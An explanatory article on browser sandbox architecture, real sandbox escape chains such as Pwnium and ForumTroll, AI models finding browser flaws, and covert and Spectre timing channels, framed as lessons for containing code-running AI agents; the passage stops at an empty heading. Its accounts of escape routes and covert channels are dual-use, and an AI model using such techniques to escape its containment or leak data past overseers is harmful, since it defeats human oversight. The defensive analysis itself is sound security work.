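# Lessons from browser sandbox escapes for containing AI agents that run code

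## What does a browser sandbox protect, and from whom?

A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. Web browsers have sandboxes because they download programs written by strangers and run them immediately on the user's computer, often without the user noticing. A typical web page contains scripts in JavaScript, the web's programming language, along with pictures, fonts and text in formats that the browser has to decode. Any of this may come from someone who wants to read the user's files or install software on the machine. The sandbox is meant to limit what such an attacker can do after exploiting a bug in the browser.

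Browser sandboxes confine code mostly with tools the operating system provides. A running program is a process, with its own memory that other processes normally cannot read. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, disks, network hardware and every process on the machine. To open a file or start another program, a process makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and the kernel checks the process's rights before granting it. A process normally has the rights of the user who started it, so it can open any file that user can open.

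### One process with all the user's rights

For about fifteen years, browsers ran as a single process. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, traces this design to NCSA Mosaic in 1993 and notes that Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 still used it. In a single-process browser, the code that decodes images shares memory and permissions with the code that stores passwords.

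That arrangement makes parsing dangerous. A parser turns a stream of bytes into a structured object, such as a page or an image, and must handle any malformed input it receives. Browser makers write most of this code in C++, which is fast but does not stop a program from writing outside the memory it has set aside. A carefully malformed file can exploit such an error to make the processor run the attacker's instructions. Memory errors are the usual cause of the worst browser flaws. According to Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, all but about 5 of the 130 critical bugs public in March 2019 plainly came from memory corruption. In a one-process browser, the attacker's instructions run as the browser itself. The kernel grants their system calls because the process belongs to the user, so one bug in an image decoder could give the attacker access to the user's whole account.

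Internet Explorer 7 on Windows Vista was a partial exception. Its "protected mode" kept a hijacked browser from writing to the user's files, though an attacker could still read them and send them away.

Fixing bugs one at a time still leaves users exposed, because some attackers know of a flaw before the maker does. A zero-day is a flaw that someone finds or exploits before its maker has a fix. Barth and colleagues assumed that the attacker had one and estimated the cost of the rest of the attack. A domain name, a valid security certificate and a host on the network cost about $5. In an earlier study, attracting a quarter of a million visitors cost about $50.

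### The split of 2008

Google builds Chrome from Chromium, an open-source browser. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) states that "code perfection is something almost impossible to achieve" in a project of that size. The developers therefore planned for the bugs they would miss and divided the browser in two.

A renderer is a low-privilege process that parses web pages and runs their scripts. The browser process is privileged and handles files, network access and windows for the renderers. Barth and colleagues call it the "browser kernel", but it is an ordinary program, not part of the operating system's kernel. A browser with several tabs open runs one browser process and roughly one renderer per tab.

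The developers put components with a long record of security flaws, such as the HTML and XML parsers, the image decoders and the JavaScript interpreter, in the renderer. The browser process kept the things worth stealing or abusing, among them the password database, the download manager, the clipboard and the cookies that web sites use to recognise returning users. This division applies even to the small icon shown beside a site's name. The browser process fetches the image file but sends it to a renderer for decoding. The renderer returns a plain grid of pixels, which the browser process copies to the screen, so a malicious icon can harm only the renderer.

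*The Rule Of 2*, a guideline that Chromium's developers now follow, allows code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privilege. The renderer processes untrustworthy input and is written in an unsafe language, so it runs without high privilege.

The split shrinks the attack surface, meaning all the code and interfaces that the contained program can reach. In a one-process browser, hostile code that gains control can reach everything the browser can. In a separate renderer, it can reach only the messages that the browser process accepts and whatever the kernel still exposes to a process with almost no rights. The remaining target is still not tiny. The 2008 renderer had about 1,000,000 lines of code, and the privileged half had about 700,000.

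The design is not Chrome's alone. Mozilla's *Sandbox Architecture* describes a similar division in Firefox, with a trusted parent process and untrusted content processes.

### One page load, step by step

When a user types the address of a news site and presses Enter, the operating system delivers the keystrokes to the browser process. Because the cursor is in the address bar, the browser process does not pass them to the page already on display.

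Chromium's *Life of a Navigation* describes what happens next. The old page can first warn the user about unsaved work. Then the browser requests the new address over the network, follows any redirects and reads the reply's headers, which show whether a document or a download is coming. If it is a document, the browser process chooses a renderer and sends it the reply in an inter-process message, a structured message from one process to another. The renderer creates the document and sends back an acknowledgement. At this point, called the "commit", the browser process updates its own record of which document the renderer holds. Much of the design's later security depends on that record because the renderer cannot edit it.

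Now the renderer can work alone for a while. It parses the HTML, builds a model of the page in memory, computes the layout and runs the scripts. A script that adds a paragraph to the page changes only the renderer's memory, so it needs no permission.

For anything outside that memory, the renderer has to send a message. Barth and colleagues describe how the browser process of 2008 handled the main cases:

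- **Fetching.** When the page needs a picture, the renderer sends the picture's address. The browser process fetches ordinary web addresses for any renderer, but it refuses most renderers the addresses of files on the user's own disk.
- **Drawing.** The renderer paints into an off-screen image. The browser process copies that image into the page area of the window, so that a page cannot paint over the address bar. (The first beta still had a hole here, an interface for drop-down menus that could draw anywhere on the screen.)
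- **Uploading.** The browser process shows the dialog in which the user picks a file, and it notes the choice. Picking the file is the permission. The renderer may then upload that file and no other, for as long as the renderer lives.
- **Downloading.** Files go into one designated directory, and the browser process rejects certain names that Windows treats specially.

An attacker who controls the renderer could bypass these messages by making system calls directly, so the operating system has to restrict what those calls can do. Chromium's *Sandbox* describes four main mechanisms for this on Windows. The renderer has a restricted token, a credential that fails nearly every check Windows makes when a process tries to open something. A job object, which sets limits on a group of processes, stops the renderer from starting other programs or using the clipboard. The renderer also runs on a separate,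 invisible desktop, which keeps it from sending messages to the user's other windows or spying on them. Finally, Windows ranks processes by "integrity level", and the renderer runs at the lowest. Later versions of Chromium also blocked renderers from making any of the system calls handled by the Windows component win32k.sys, which put a large part of the kernel out of reach.

The renderer has few rights, so the browser process opens nearly everything the renderer needs and passes it the open connection.

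The sandbox has known gaps. The older FAT32 disk format, common on USB sticks when the sandbox was designed, stores no access rules, so the restricted token does not block access to files there. In 2008, plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox by default, with the user's full rights, because web sites depended on them and they could not work inside it. The kernel is a more lasting weakness, because sandboxed code on Windows can always make some system calls, and a bug in how the kernel handles one of them may defeat every restriction described above.

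### How much the split would have caught

Barth and colleagues checked their design against every flaw patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008, working out which half of Chromium each would have been in. Of the 129 flaws, 87 would have been in the renderer, the sandboxed half. The sandbox was meant for the 54 flaws that let an attacker run their own code, and 38 of those (70 percent) would have been in the renderer.

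Another 11 code-execution flaws were in the browser process, and the remaining 5 fitted neither half. Eight of the 11 did not involve memory errors. Instead, the browser passed badly checked input to a system call, for instance when it opened another program to handle an unusual kind of link. More sandboxing would not have helped with these, because some part of the browser has to make the call.

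The people who built the system made this estimate retrospectively, using bugs in other companies' browsers, and they call the number of flaws an imperfect measure. The estimate cannot show what attackers would do once a renderer bug was no longer enough. It does support the narrower point that the design put the most fragile code inside the sandbox.

Because of a flaw found during development, the renderer's XML parser would try to fetch material from any address a document named and let the document read it. The browser process blocked these requests when they were for files on the user's disk, but allowed them when they were for other web sites. The sandbox therefore protected the computer but not the other sites.

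### Protecting web sites from each other

That was a deliberate limit. The same-origin policy, which separates web sites, is older than any of these sandboxes. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin as the combination of scheme (roughly, the protocol), host (the server's full name) and port (a numbered channel on that server). The encrypted and unencrypted versions of example.com are two different origins, and www.example.com is another. Under the policy, a script may freely use content from its own origin but generally may not read content from a different one. The web as people know it depends on large exceptions to this policy. A page may show pictures, run scripts and apply style sheets from anywhere, and it may send requests anywhere.

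In the 2008 design, the renderer alone enforced this policy. The developers chose this for compatibility and to keep the browser process simple. An attacker who took over a renderer could therefore bypass the policy and, according to Barth and colleagues, obtain the cookies for every site and read every password stored in the browser. Reis, Barth and Pizano explain in *Browser Security* that every renderer had access to all cookies because a page can embed images from any site, and each image request may carry that site's cookies. Pages from different origins also sometimes shared a process.

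Charles Reis, who worked on Chrome from before its launch, recalled in Chromium's *What's Up With Site Isolation* (2023) that the renderer used to name an origin and request its cookie, and the browser process would supply it. "Now, it sounds crazy," he said. The design was reasonable in 2008, when malware was the urgent problem. But as people moved their email and banking onto the web, attackers had less and less need for the files on the disk.

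### Assuming that the attacker is already inside

Chromium's sandbox guidelines now tell developers to treat a sandboxed process as malicious almost from the moment it starts. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) calls the adversary a "renderer exploit attacker", who can run any code in the renderer, read all of its memory and send false messages to the browser process.

The browser process therefore cannot rely on a renderer to report which site it represents. It has to check its own record, which it updated at the commit. That record can identify the site only if each renderer holds a single site. Site isolation ensures this by keeping each web site's data in its own process. (A "site" here is a little broader than an origin and includes all the subdomains of a registered name.) Chrome has done this by default on desktop computers since version 67, according to Chromium's *Site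 Isolation Design Document*.

Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* describes the protections that should hold even when an attacker is running native code inside a renderer. The attacker should not be able to read or write another site's cookies, saved passwords or stored data. The attacker also should not be able to access the microphone or the user's location without consent, or make the address bar show a false address. If a renderer reports an address it has no right to use, the browser process kills it. The developers treat any new hole in these protections as a security bug and may pay the person who reports it.

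The same list also includes gaps in the protection. Images and some other file types are unprotected by default when they come from another site. A hijacked renderer can still fake some user clicks, for example to open unlimited pop-up windows. On Android, where memory is scarce, only some sites get their own process, mainly those where the user has entered a password.

The modern design can therefore fail in two ways. A site isolation bypass gives the attacker another site's data. In a sandbox escape, the attacker gets out of the renderer and into the browser process or the operating system. Reis ranks the escape as much worse, because it can give the attacker control of the whole computer.

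A code-executing agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, using tools to write and run programs. Like a web page's script, its code often runs before anyone has read it, and may have been shaped partly by text that strangers wrote. Paul Kinlan of Google, whom Willison quotes in *the browser is the sandbox*, was looking for a safe place to run such agents when he noticed that browsers had been running "incredibly hostile, untrusted code" for 30 years.

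## How do attackers get out of a browser sandbox?

Attackers usually get out with an escape chain, which is two or more flaws used in sequence. The first flaw lets them run code inside the renderer, and the rest let that code out of the sandbox. Chromium Blog's *Pwnium 2* (2012) describes a short chain used at a Google contest in October 2012. A researcher known as Pinkie Pie took over a renderer through a flaw in the code that draws vector images, then got out through a flaw in the layer that carries messages between Chrome's processes.

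Neither kind of flaw is much use to an attacker alone. A flaw in the renderer gives the attacker control of a process with almost no rights. A web page usually cannot exploit a flaw in the messaging layer, because only an attacker who already controls the renderer can write raw messages to the browser process.

### The ways out

The most direct route is to attack the browser process, which has the user's rights and must read messages from every renderer. A mistake in handling one of those messages can give an attacker the same rights.

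Another route goes through Chrome's graphics process, which sends commands to the graphics hardware and has a looser sandbox than the renderer's. An attacker who gets there gains some rights but normally needs another flaw to get out. The last route leads into the operating system's kernel, either directly from the renderer or through the graphics process. A kernel flaw is the most valuable to an attacker because the kernel enforces all the other restrictions.

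Recent attacks on Android phones have combined these routes. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review of zero-days (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), describes a chain of three flaws. One gave the attackers control of the renderer, another in the software for Mali graphics chips gave them control of the graphics process, and a third was in the Linux kernel, which Android uses. A similar chain exploited Qualcomm's graphics software. In another case the attackers skipped the graphics process and went from the renderer into an Android service with system-level rights.

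### The Pwnium chains of March 2012

The first Pwnium contest, in March 2012, produced two much longer exploit chains. Pinkie Pie's used six flaws, which the Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012) describes in order.

He started with Native Client, a Chrome feature for running compiled programs in a sandbox even tighter than the renderer's. Ordinary web pages were not supposed to be able to use it, but a flaw in how Chrome loaded pages ahead of time let his page start a Native Client program. The program had few rights, but it could send drawing commands to the graphics process. An arithmetic error in the code that read those commands let him corrupt memory in that process and run his own code there.

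From the graphics process, he impersonated a more privileged renderer instead of attacking the browser process's memory. For a brief moment after Chrome started a new renderer, the graphics process could connect to that renderer's message channel first and pose as the renderer. Another flaw let him choose which renderer to impersonate, and he chose the one that ran Chrome's extension manager, which could make requests to the browser process that ordinary renderers could not. The last two flaws were missing checks on those requests. He used them to install a plug-in without the user's confirmation, and it ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights.

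Sergey Glazunov's exploit chain involved no memory corruption. Chromium Blog's *A Tale Of Two Pwnies (Part 2)* (2012) counts about 14 bugs, quirks and missed chances for hardening in it. Chrome builds some of its own screens, such as the list of downloads, as web pages with privileged functions. Glazunov began with a flaw that let a script from one site run inside a page from another. He used it to move from a web page to an internal error page, then to an internal page with a few privileges, and finally to the downloads page, which could fetch a program and open it.

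The browser process should have stopped Glazunov. It kept its own record of which processes were allowed to use the privileged functions, and a web page could not edit that record. But Glazunov got Chrome to revisit an internal page in a way that made the browser process itself wrongly mark his process as privileged.

Judging by its number in Chromium's bug tracker, both men used that same navigation flaw. Most of the other flaws in their chains were also logic errors. In 2008, Barth and colleagues found the same pattern among the flaws they assigned to the browser process.

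Google's engineers blocked both exploits within 24 hours. They later fixed the individual bugs and made the internal pages harder to abuse in general. A long exploit chain is fragile because fixing any one bug breaks it. But several of these bugs would have looked minor on their own, and a developer who ranked bugs by the harm each could do alone might have put off fixing them.

### Operation ForumTroll

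In mid-March 2025, the security company Kaspersky detected infections from a real espionage campaign, Operation ForumTroll, at Russian media outlets, universities and government bodies. Kaspersky's report, *Operation ForumTroll*, describes emails that posed as invitations to an academic forum, the Primakov Readings. Each email contained a personalized link, and opening it in Chrome was enough to infect the computer.

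The escape used a flaw publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-2783. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori*, published that October, explains the cause. A Windows program refers to an open file or a running process by a handle, a number that also carries the right to use that file or process. Renderers cannot pass handles to each other, so Chrome's browser process does it for them. Windows also reserves a few special numbers that refer, roughly, to whatever program is using them. Chrome's code checked for one of these numbers but missed another. When the browser process passed on the missed number, Windows treated it as referring to the browser process and gave the renderer a real handle to part of that process.

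Kaspersky wrote that the exploit bypassed the sandbox "as if it didn't even exist". The browser process made an ordinary request, and Windows handled it according to its own rules. No step in the escape required memory corruption.

Kaspersky never obtained the exploit that took over the renderer, because that would have meant waiting for another wave of attacks and leaving users at risk. It reported the sandbox escape to Google, which released a fix on 25 March. The fix disabled the whole exploit chain, even though nobody had identified the renderer exploit. The attackers may still have been able to take over the renderer, but they needed a new way to escape the sandbox.

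After Chrome's repair, Firefox's developers checked their own code and found a similar pattern, CVE-2025-2857, which Mozilla (2025) announced on 27 March. A compromised child process could use it to get an "unintentionally powerful handle" from the parent process. The flaw affected Firefox only on Windows. Two browsers on one operating system can share a flaw of this kind, so a second browser is a weaker safeguard than it looks.

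Within weeks, on 22 April, a researcher called Micky reported another logic flaw, CVE-2025-4609, also in the library that handles messages between Chrome's processes. An earlier Chrome bug had inspired him, according to Risky Bulletin's *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug*. Gough, a Chrome security engineer, says in his talk *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)* that his team repaired the immediate causes of both flaws, then analysed and hardened the surrounding code. Kaspersky expects more flaws of this kind in other programs and in Windows itself, since the special numbers date from a time when they saved scarce computing power, and much software still encounters them.

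Kaspersky at first attributed the campaign to a state-sponsored group. By October it had linked the attackers' tools to Memento Labs, an Italian spyware company formerly called Hacking Team. So an attacker who can't write an escape from the Chrome sandbox can buy one.

### Are there fewer attacks on browsers?

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was public. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of them, down from much of the total in 2021 and 2022. Google revises these figures as it learns of older attacks. SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024* gives the totals reported a year earlier.

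| Year | Total, earlier count | Total, count of March 2026 | Of these, in operating systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 63 | not given | not given |
| 2023 | 98 | 100 | 33 |
| 2024 | 75 | 78 | 31 |
| 2025 | not yet counted | 90 | 39 |

The total number of zero-days has gone up and down without a clear trend, so attackers have not given up on them. Either attackers have used fewer in browsers, or investigators have caught fewer there. Charrier and colleagues think that hardening works, but also that attackers have become better at hiding.

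Easier targets elsewhere could explain some of the change. Flaws in business software and network equipment reached a record 43 in 2025, or 48 percent of the total. Many were simple mistakes, such as a device that ran commands an attacker had slipped into its input. Devices at the edge of a company's network also tend to lack software that detects intrusions. But growth in these flaws only lowers browsers' share of the total and does not account for the fall in detected browser attacks, which Charrier and colleagues put at a historical low. A spyware company whose customer wants the contents of one journalist's phone also can't use a hacked firewall in place of a browser exploit.

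ForumTroll is good evidence that attackers hide their exploits. Its website checked each visitor before sending an exploit, the links expired quickly, and the renderer exploit was gone by the time anyone looked. Kaspersky traced Memento Labs' spyware back to attacks in 2022, three years before it could name the maker. If a well-resourced security company recovered only part of this exploit chain, others have probably gone undetected. Still, detected zero-days in mobile operating systems rose from 9 to 15 in 2025, partly because researchers recovered more complete chains. The same spyware companies attack phones and browsers, so better hiding should have reduced detections in both.

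The best evidence that browser sandboxes have been hardened is that none of the 2025 escapes in Google's review worked against the sandbox in general, as some had in 2021 and 2023. Each depended on a particular operating system or graphics chip. Attackers seem to have shifted to the places where the browser interacts with other developers' software.

Attackers' move to flaws outside the browser also affects the count of browser zero-days. If an attacker escapes Chrome's sandbox through a flaw in Android or in a chip maker's library, a tally by product will probably list the flaw under operating systems or hardware, even though the victim's phone was infected by opening a web page. Hardening probably explains much of the fall in browser zero-days, but the fall overstates how much safer browsing has become.

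### What the repairs achieved

The clearest result from limiting renderers' system calls came from blocking access to win32k.sys, a part of the Windows kernel. In *Attacking Chrome IPC* (2018), nedwill said that full chains against Chrome on Windows had been very rare since then, and dated the last successful one at a competition to 2015. With that part of the kernel closed off, the search for escapes shifted to the browser process. nedwill tested the messages between Chrome's processes by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which ones break it. He found many flaws and used one in a full chain that he demonstrated at a contest in 2018.

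**The Rule of 2.** Code that breaks this rule gives some idea of what it prevents. Some Samsung phones had a service that scanned incoming pictures with an image library written in C++, and the library ran with all of the service's rights. As Charrier and colleagues report, attackers needed one memory error to reach every photo and video on the phone. They did not need a chain, because there was no sandbox between the parser and the data. (Google has not confirmed that attackers used this flaw before Samsung fixed it. It has confirmed that for two flaws with the same conditions.)

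**Memory safety.** The compiler for the programming language Rust rejects most code that could corrupt memory. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says that the vast majority of Chromium is still in C++, so its developers also add protections to the old code. One of them, MiraclePtr, guards against "use after free" errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. Google credits MiraclePtr with a major reduction in these bugs, but expects protections of this type to bring diminishing returns within a few years because each check slows the program.

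The longer-term plan is to rewrite the components with the worst security records, such as image decoders and font code, in Rust. Under the Rule of 2, a parser written in a safe language may also handle untrustworthy input in the browser process, without a sandbox. Bawa (2026), in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, reports that Chrome's security team has begun moving ChildProcessSecurityPolicy to Rust. This component checks what each renderer may access, so it must enforce those limits even when a renderer sends false information about its site. The new version was running as an experiment in Canary, Chrome's least tested public edition.

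None of this would have stopped ForumTroll, because Rust does not check which handles a renderer should have. Gough expects his colleagues to eventually fix all the memory errors, after which "only logic bugs will remain".

**A sandbox inside the renderer.** Many exploit chains begin with a memory error in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The V8 sandbox confines the error's effects to a set region of the renderer's memory, which makes it harder for the attacker to run their own code. This adds a step at the start of the chain. According to Black Hat's *Let the Cache Cache and Let the WebAssembly Assemble* (2024), the summary of a conference talk, the version in Chrome 123 broke every publicly known technique for escaping the V8 sandbox. That was a real gain, but it was measured only against published techniques. Google pays for new ones, and by November 2024 it had enough to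 open a collection of past bypasses for researchers to study, according to Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*.

Google paid $60,000 for a full Chrome exploit chain in 2012. Kovacs, in *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*, reports that a researcher named Micky received the maximum reward of $250,000 for his 2025 escape, which worked in 70 to 80 percent of attempts. The highest single reward in 2024 was $110,000. SecurityWeek writes that in 2026 a full chain still earns up to $250,000 and defeating MiraclePtr earns another $250,000, but that rewards for individual bugs may fall.

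The prices Google pays for reported sandbox escapes have risen since 2012, which fits the view that escapes have become harder. But Google sets these prices itself, so they measure difficulty only loosely. Micky's case shows the benefit of paying for reports more clearly. He reported a flaw in the same part of Chrome that spies had just exploited, and Google fixed it in about three weeks.

Chromium's source code is public, so attackers can see a fix as soon as a developer submits it, work out the flaw, and attack people who have not yet updated. Google says ordinary fixes take weeks to reach most users, though it moves serious ones directly into the current release. It is switching to a major release every two weeks with weekly security updates, and is testing two security updates a week. Chrome downloads updates automatically, but many people put off the restart that installs them, so Google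 is working on replacing the renderer and graphics processes one at a time while the browser keeps running.

Fast patching limits how long attackers can exploit a known flaw, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Until recently, finding such a flaw took rare expertise.

### When finding flaws becomes cheap

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, from April 2026, describes how browser security depended on the scarcity of people who could find exploitable flaws. Browser makers had long considered it unrealistic to get rid of all exploits, so they aimed to make them so costly that "only actors with functionally unlimited budgets can afford them". Fuzzing covered some code well and other code badly, and the remaining flaws were left to the few elite researchers who could find them by reasoning through the source.

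AI models had started doing this work by 2025, when an agent called Big Sleep found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code, according to Google. The numbers rose sharply in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. The researchers then asked the model to write exploits for the bugs it had found. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000, and two succeeded, both in a test setup with the sandbox removed. Firefox's sandbox would have contained them. The researchers did not expect exploit writing to lag behind bug finding for long.

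A stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 flaws for the release of Firefox 150 in April, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla does not usually test whether an attacker could exploit a bug, so these counts may include some that no attacker could use. Even a high-severity bug is rarely enough on its own to take over Firefox.

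Several of the bugs Mozilla published were sandbox escapes. The models looking for them could freely rewrite the code on the sandboxed side, which simulates an attacker who already controls that process. Fuzzing had always been bad at finding bugs at this boundary. In one case, a hijacked content process could send the parent process a wallpaper image to decode. Finding this bug required understanding which data the parent process should trust. Chromium's developers avoided the same danger in 2008 by sending website icons to a renderer for decoding. Another flaw let code escape from RLBox, which Firefox uses to confine third-party libraries within a process.

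Early in 2026, Google's own AI system found an escape that let a compromised renderer make the browser process read files on the user's disk. The browser process was originally designed partly to refuse such requests, but the flaw had survived for more than 13 years. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. By the end of July the year's total had passed 1,800, and Google confirmed that the surge was due to AI, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*.

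Mozilla's list includes a 15-year-old flaw and a 20-year-old one. Experts had examined these browsers for all that time, with large rewards on offer, yet many escapes went unfound or at least unreported. The sandboxes held partly because finding escapes took so much effort. When finding them takes less effort, an unchanged sandbox gives less protection.

Mozilla thinks the use of machines to find flaws will end well for defenders. Attackers have had an advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw, while defenders had to find them all. That advantage would disappear if a machine could find every flaw a human can. Mozilla had seen no flaw from Mythos that an elite researcher could not have found, and it argues that "the defects are finite".

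Each flaw that a browser maker fixes is one fewer for attackers to use. But attackers can scan the same public code, and the supply of flaws is finite only if the code stops changing. Google says that bulk scans cannot keep up with Chrome's development, so it also checks each change as developers submit it. In May those checks stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users. In August, the release notes for Chrome 152 still listed 327 security fixes (Google, 2026).

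Fixing bugs is also slower than finding them. Those notes include a critical memory error in a graphics component that an outside researcher had reported on 27 March, more than four months earlier. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and few software projects have that many people available. The makers of kernels and graphics drivers have to fix bugs quickly too, since recent escapes used bugs in their code.

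Freezing JavaScript prototypes, a different kind of defence, worked well against the models. Prototypes are shared templates from which objects inherit behaviour, and researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with those in the parent process. Instead of repairing each case separately, Mozilla froze the prototypes by default so that nobody can alter them. Mozilla reports that when its engineers later read the logs of their AI bug hunts, they found many attempts to escape by this route, which the frozen prototypes had stopped. This is one company's account of tests on its own browser, but the models were skilled and made many attempts. More skill or more attempts would not have helped them along that route, because they could not alter the prototypes.

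## How can data leak when nobody escapes?

A program can leak information without escaping its sandbox. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Designers already knew how to stop such a program from opening unauthorized files. Lampson asked how to stop it from passing the customer's data to the program's owner, which he called the confinement problem. Such leaks are harder to detect than wrong answers because they usually leave no evidence.

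His list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones, such as the program saving the data in its owner's directory or keeping it in memory until the owner next calls it. Less obviously, if the owner gets a copy of the bill, the program could encode a few bits in the amount. If the system doesn't let one program write to a file while another reads it, the program can signal by opening and closing a file it is allowed to read, and a second program can detect the pattern from when its own attempts to write to the file fail. The program can also vary how much it computes and how much it uses the disk, while the second program measures how the machine slows down and speeds up. A suitable code will get the message through however faint that signal is, though perhaps very slowly.

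Lampson called this use of the machine's load a covert channel. In a covert channel, a willing sender passes messages through something not meant to carry them. A side channel leaks information through timing or shared hardware, without anyone breaking an access rule, and the program whose data leaks does not take part.

Lampson's strictest remedy was to forbid the program from calling any other program. He rejected this as "quite impractical", because even innocent requests to the operating system can carry a message. For covert channels, he proposed that the operating system control the program's effect on the machine, for instance by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk accesses. Where that was too wasteful, the customer could accept a limit on how fast the channel leaked data.

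Steven Lipner replied in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he thought the other channels could be closed with little overhead, but closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably. To close a timing channel, the system would have to show each program a virtual time that depended only on that program's own activity. Lipner was not sure this could work, because users can also tell the time from outside the system. Browser makers faced the same problem in 2018.

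### How Spectre gets around a check

Browsers used to rely on JavaScript's own rules to separate programs within a process. A script can't read from a memory address of its choice, and when it asks for an item in a list, the JavaScript engine first checks that the list is long enough. In principle, a language with such checks can separate programs as firmly as running them in different processes does. Researchers have built operating systems on this idea, with all programs in one shared memory.

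Spectre, a class of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, gets around the check without any bug in the engine. To save time, a modern processor predicts the outcome of a check instead of waiting for it, and starts on the instructions that would follow. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and restores the values that the program can see. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) explains that people had therefore assumed wrong predictions did not affect security.

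But the processor does not restore its cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. An attacker's script can lead the processor to wrongly predict that a check will pass. The processor then briefly works with a value from beyond the end of the list, and that value affects what is in the cache. The script never receives the value, but it can time how long the processor takes to fetch some of the script's own data. Data already in the cache arrives faster, so the timings reveal the value.

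In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, who worked on V8 at Google, describe the leak with a small mathematical model. Let Σ be the set of states a program can see, such as the contents of its memory, and let Δ be the set of complete hardware states, including caches and predictors. A function R maps hardware states to the visible states they represent. The processor is correct if its steps through Δ, translated by R, produce the results the program should see in Σ.

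R maps many hardware states to the same visible state. A program can therefore take in a 0 or a 1 and finish in the same visible state either way, but leave the hardware in a different state for each. This can happen even on a processor that has been proved correct. The program can recover the bit with just a clock, because some hardware states are faster than others. Caches and predictors speed up processors by creating these differences, so McIlroy and colleagues regard the leaks as fundamental design flaws that no maker can repair like an ordinary bug.

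Older timing attacks could reveal only data that a program was computing with, mostly encryption keys, so developers could harden the few routines that handled keys. Spectre exposes everything in the process's memory, including data the program isn't using. Mcilroy and colleagues built what they call a universal read gadget, a function that follows every rule of the language, takes a memory address and a bit number, and returns that bit. The gadget can't change memory, but because of it they no longer trusted the language as a barrier and concluded that speculation on existing hardware defeats "all language-enforced confidentiality".

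In Chrome, a hostile page could read data from any other site in its renderer process without exploiting a browser bug or escaping the sandbox. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (2018) told developers to assume that a page's code can reliably read all the data in that process.

### Coarser clocks

A single cache access is faster than a memory access by around a billionth of a second. V8's *A year with Spectre* describes how browser makers tried to deny scripts a clock precise enough to detect this difference. Chrome coarsened the resolution of its most precise web timer from 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) to 100 and added random variation. Other browsers chose resolutions between 20 microseconds and a millisecond.

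All the browser makers also switched off SharedArrayBuffer, which lets parts of a web program run at the same time and share memory. One part can count continuously while another reads the count, which gives the program a clock precise to about a nanosecond. V8's developers called the removal unprecedented. According to Reis and colleagues, it broke web applications that relied on the feature, including the design program AutoCAD.

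These changes stopped scripts from directly timing a single cache access, but scripts could still enlarge the timing difference between cached and uncached data. V8's developers soon had test attacks with differences of up to 600 microseconds, six times Chrome's new timer resolution, and later found ways to enlarge the difference without limit.

Making a clock coarser doesn't stop timing leaks, and the definition of a clock in McIlroy and colleagues' model shows why. A clock's reading after n hardware steps, C(n), may be imprecise, but it must stay within a fixed distance B of rn, where r is a steady rate, so |C(n) − rn| ≤ B. A clock that broke this rule wouldn't be much use for telling the time. But if a program can add up a tiny timing difference often enough, the total eventually exceeds any fixed B.

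Reis and colleagues add that the web offers too many ways to build a timer for anyone to find them all. *PhotoFinish* (2026) distinguishes cached data from data in main memory without using a clock, and it succeeded in every browser configuration tested. The experiment needed shared memory, and it measured only how well the method could tell the two apart; it did not steal any data. Still, it leaves little reason to think that removing a browser's clocks would make it safe.

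### Changing the compiler

V8 translates JavaScript into machine code, so its developers could also change the code it produced. They first tried inserting instructions that make the processor wait at each critical check, along with a related protection for indirect jumps. This made programs two to three times slower on Octane, a standard speed test.

The version they shipped lets the processor run ahead but keeps it from leaking forbidden data. The compiler reserves a value that stays 1 while the program is on the path its checks allow and becomes 0 on a wrongly predicted path. It then masks everything the program loads from memory with this value, which works like multiplication. Data loaded on the correct path is unchanged, while forbidden data loaded on a wrong path becomes 0 before it can leave a trace in the cache. This slowed Octane by less than 20 percent.

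The V8 team also gave up on this defence, partly because it could not cover every kind of prediction. In Spectre variant 4, the processor wrongly predicts that a read does not depend on an earlier write, so it continues with an out-of-date value. The team judged that software could not effectively prevent this, even after a "heroic effort" by Apple's engineers.

The defences were also hard to maintain. At least once, a later compiler improvement effectively undid an important one. The defences also made the compiler more complicated, which could introduce flaws, and took up engineers' time when V8 had worse problems, such as ordinary memory errors, which let an attacker read data faster than Spectre does.

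### Moving the secrets

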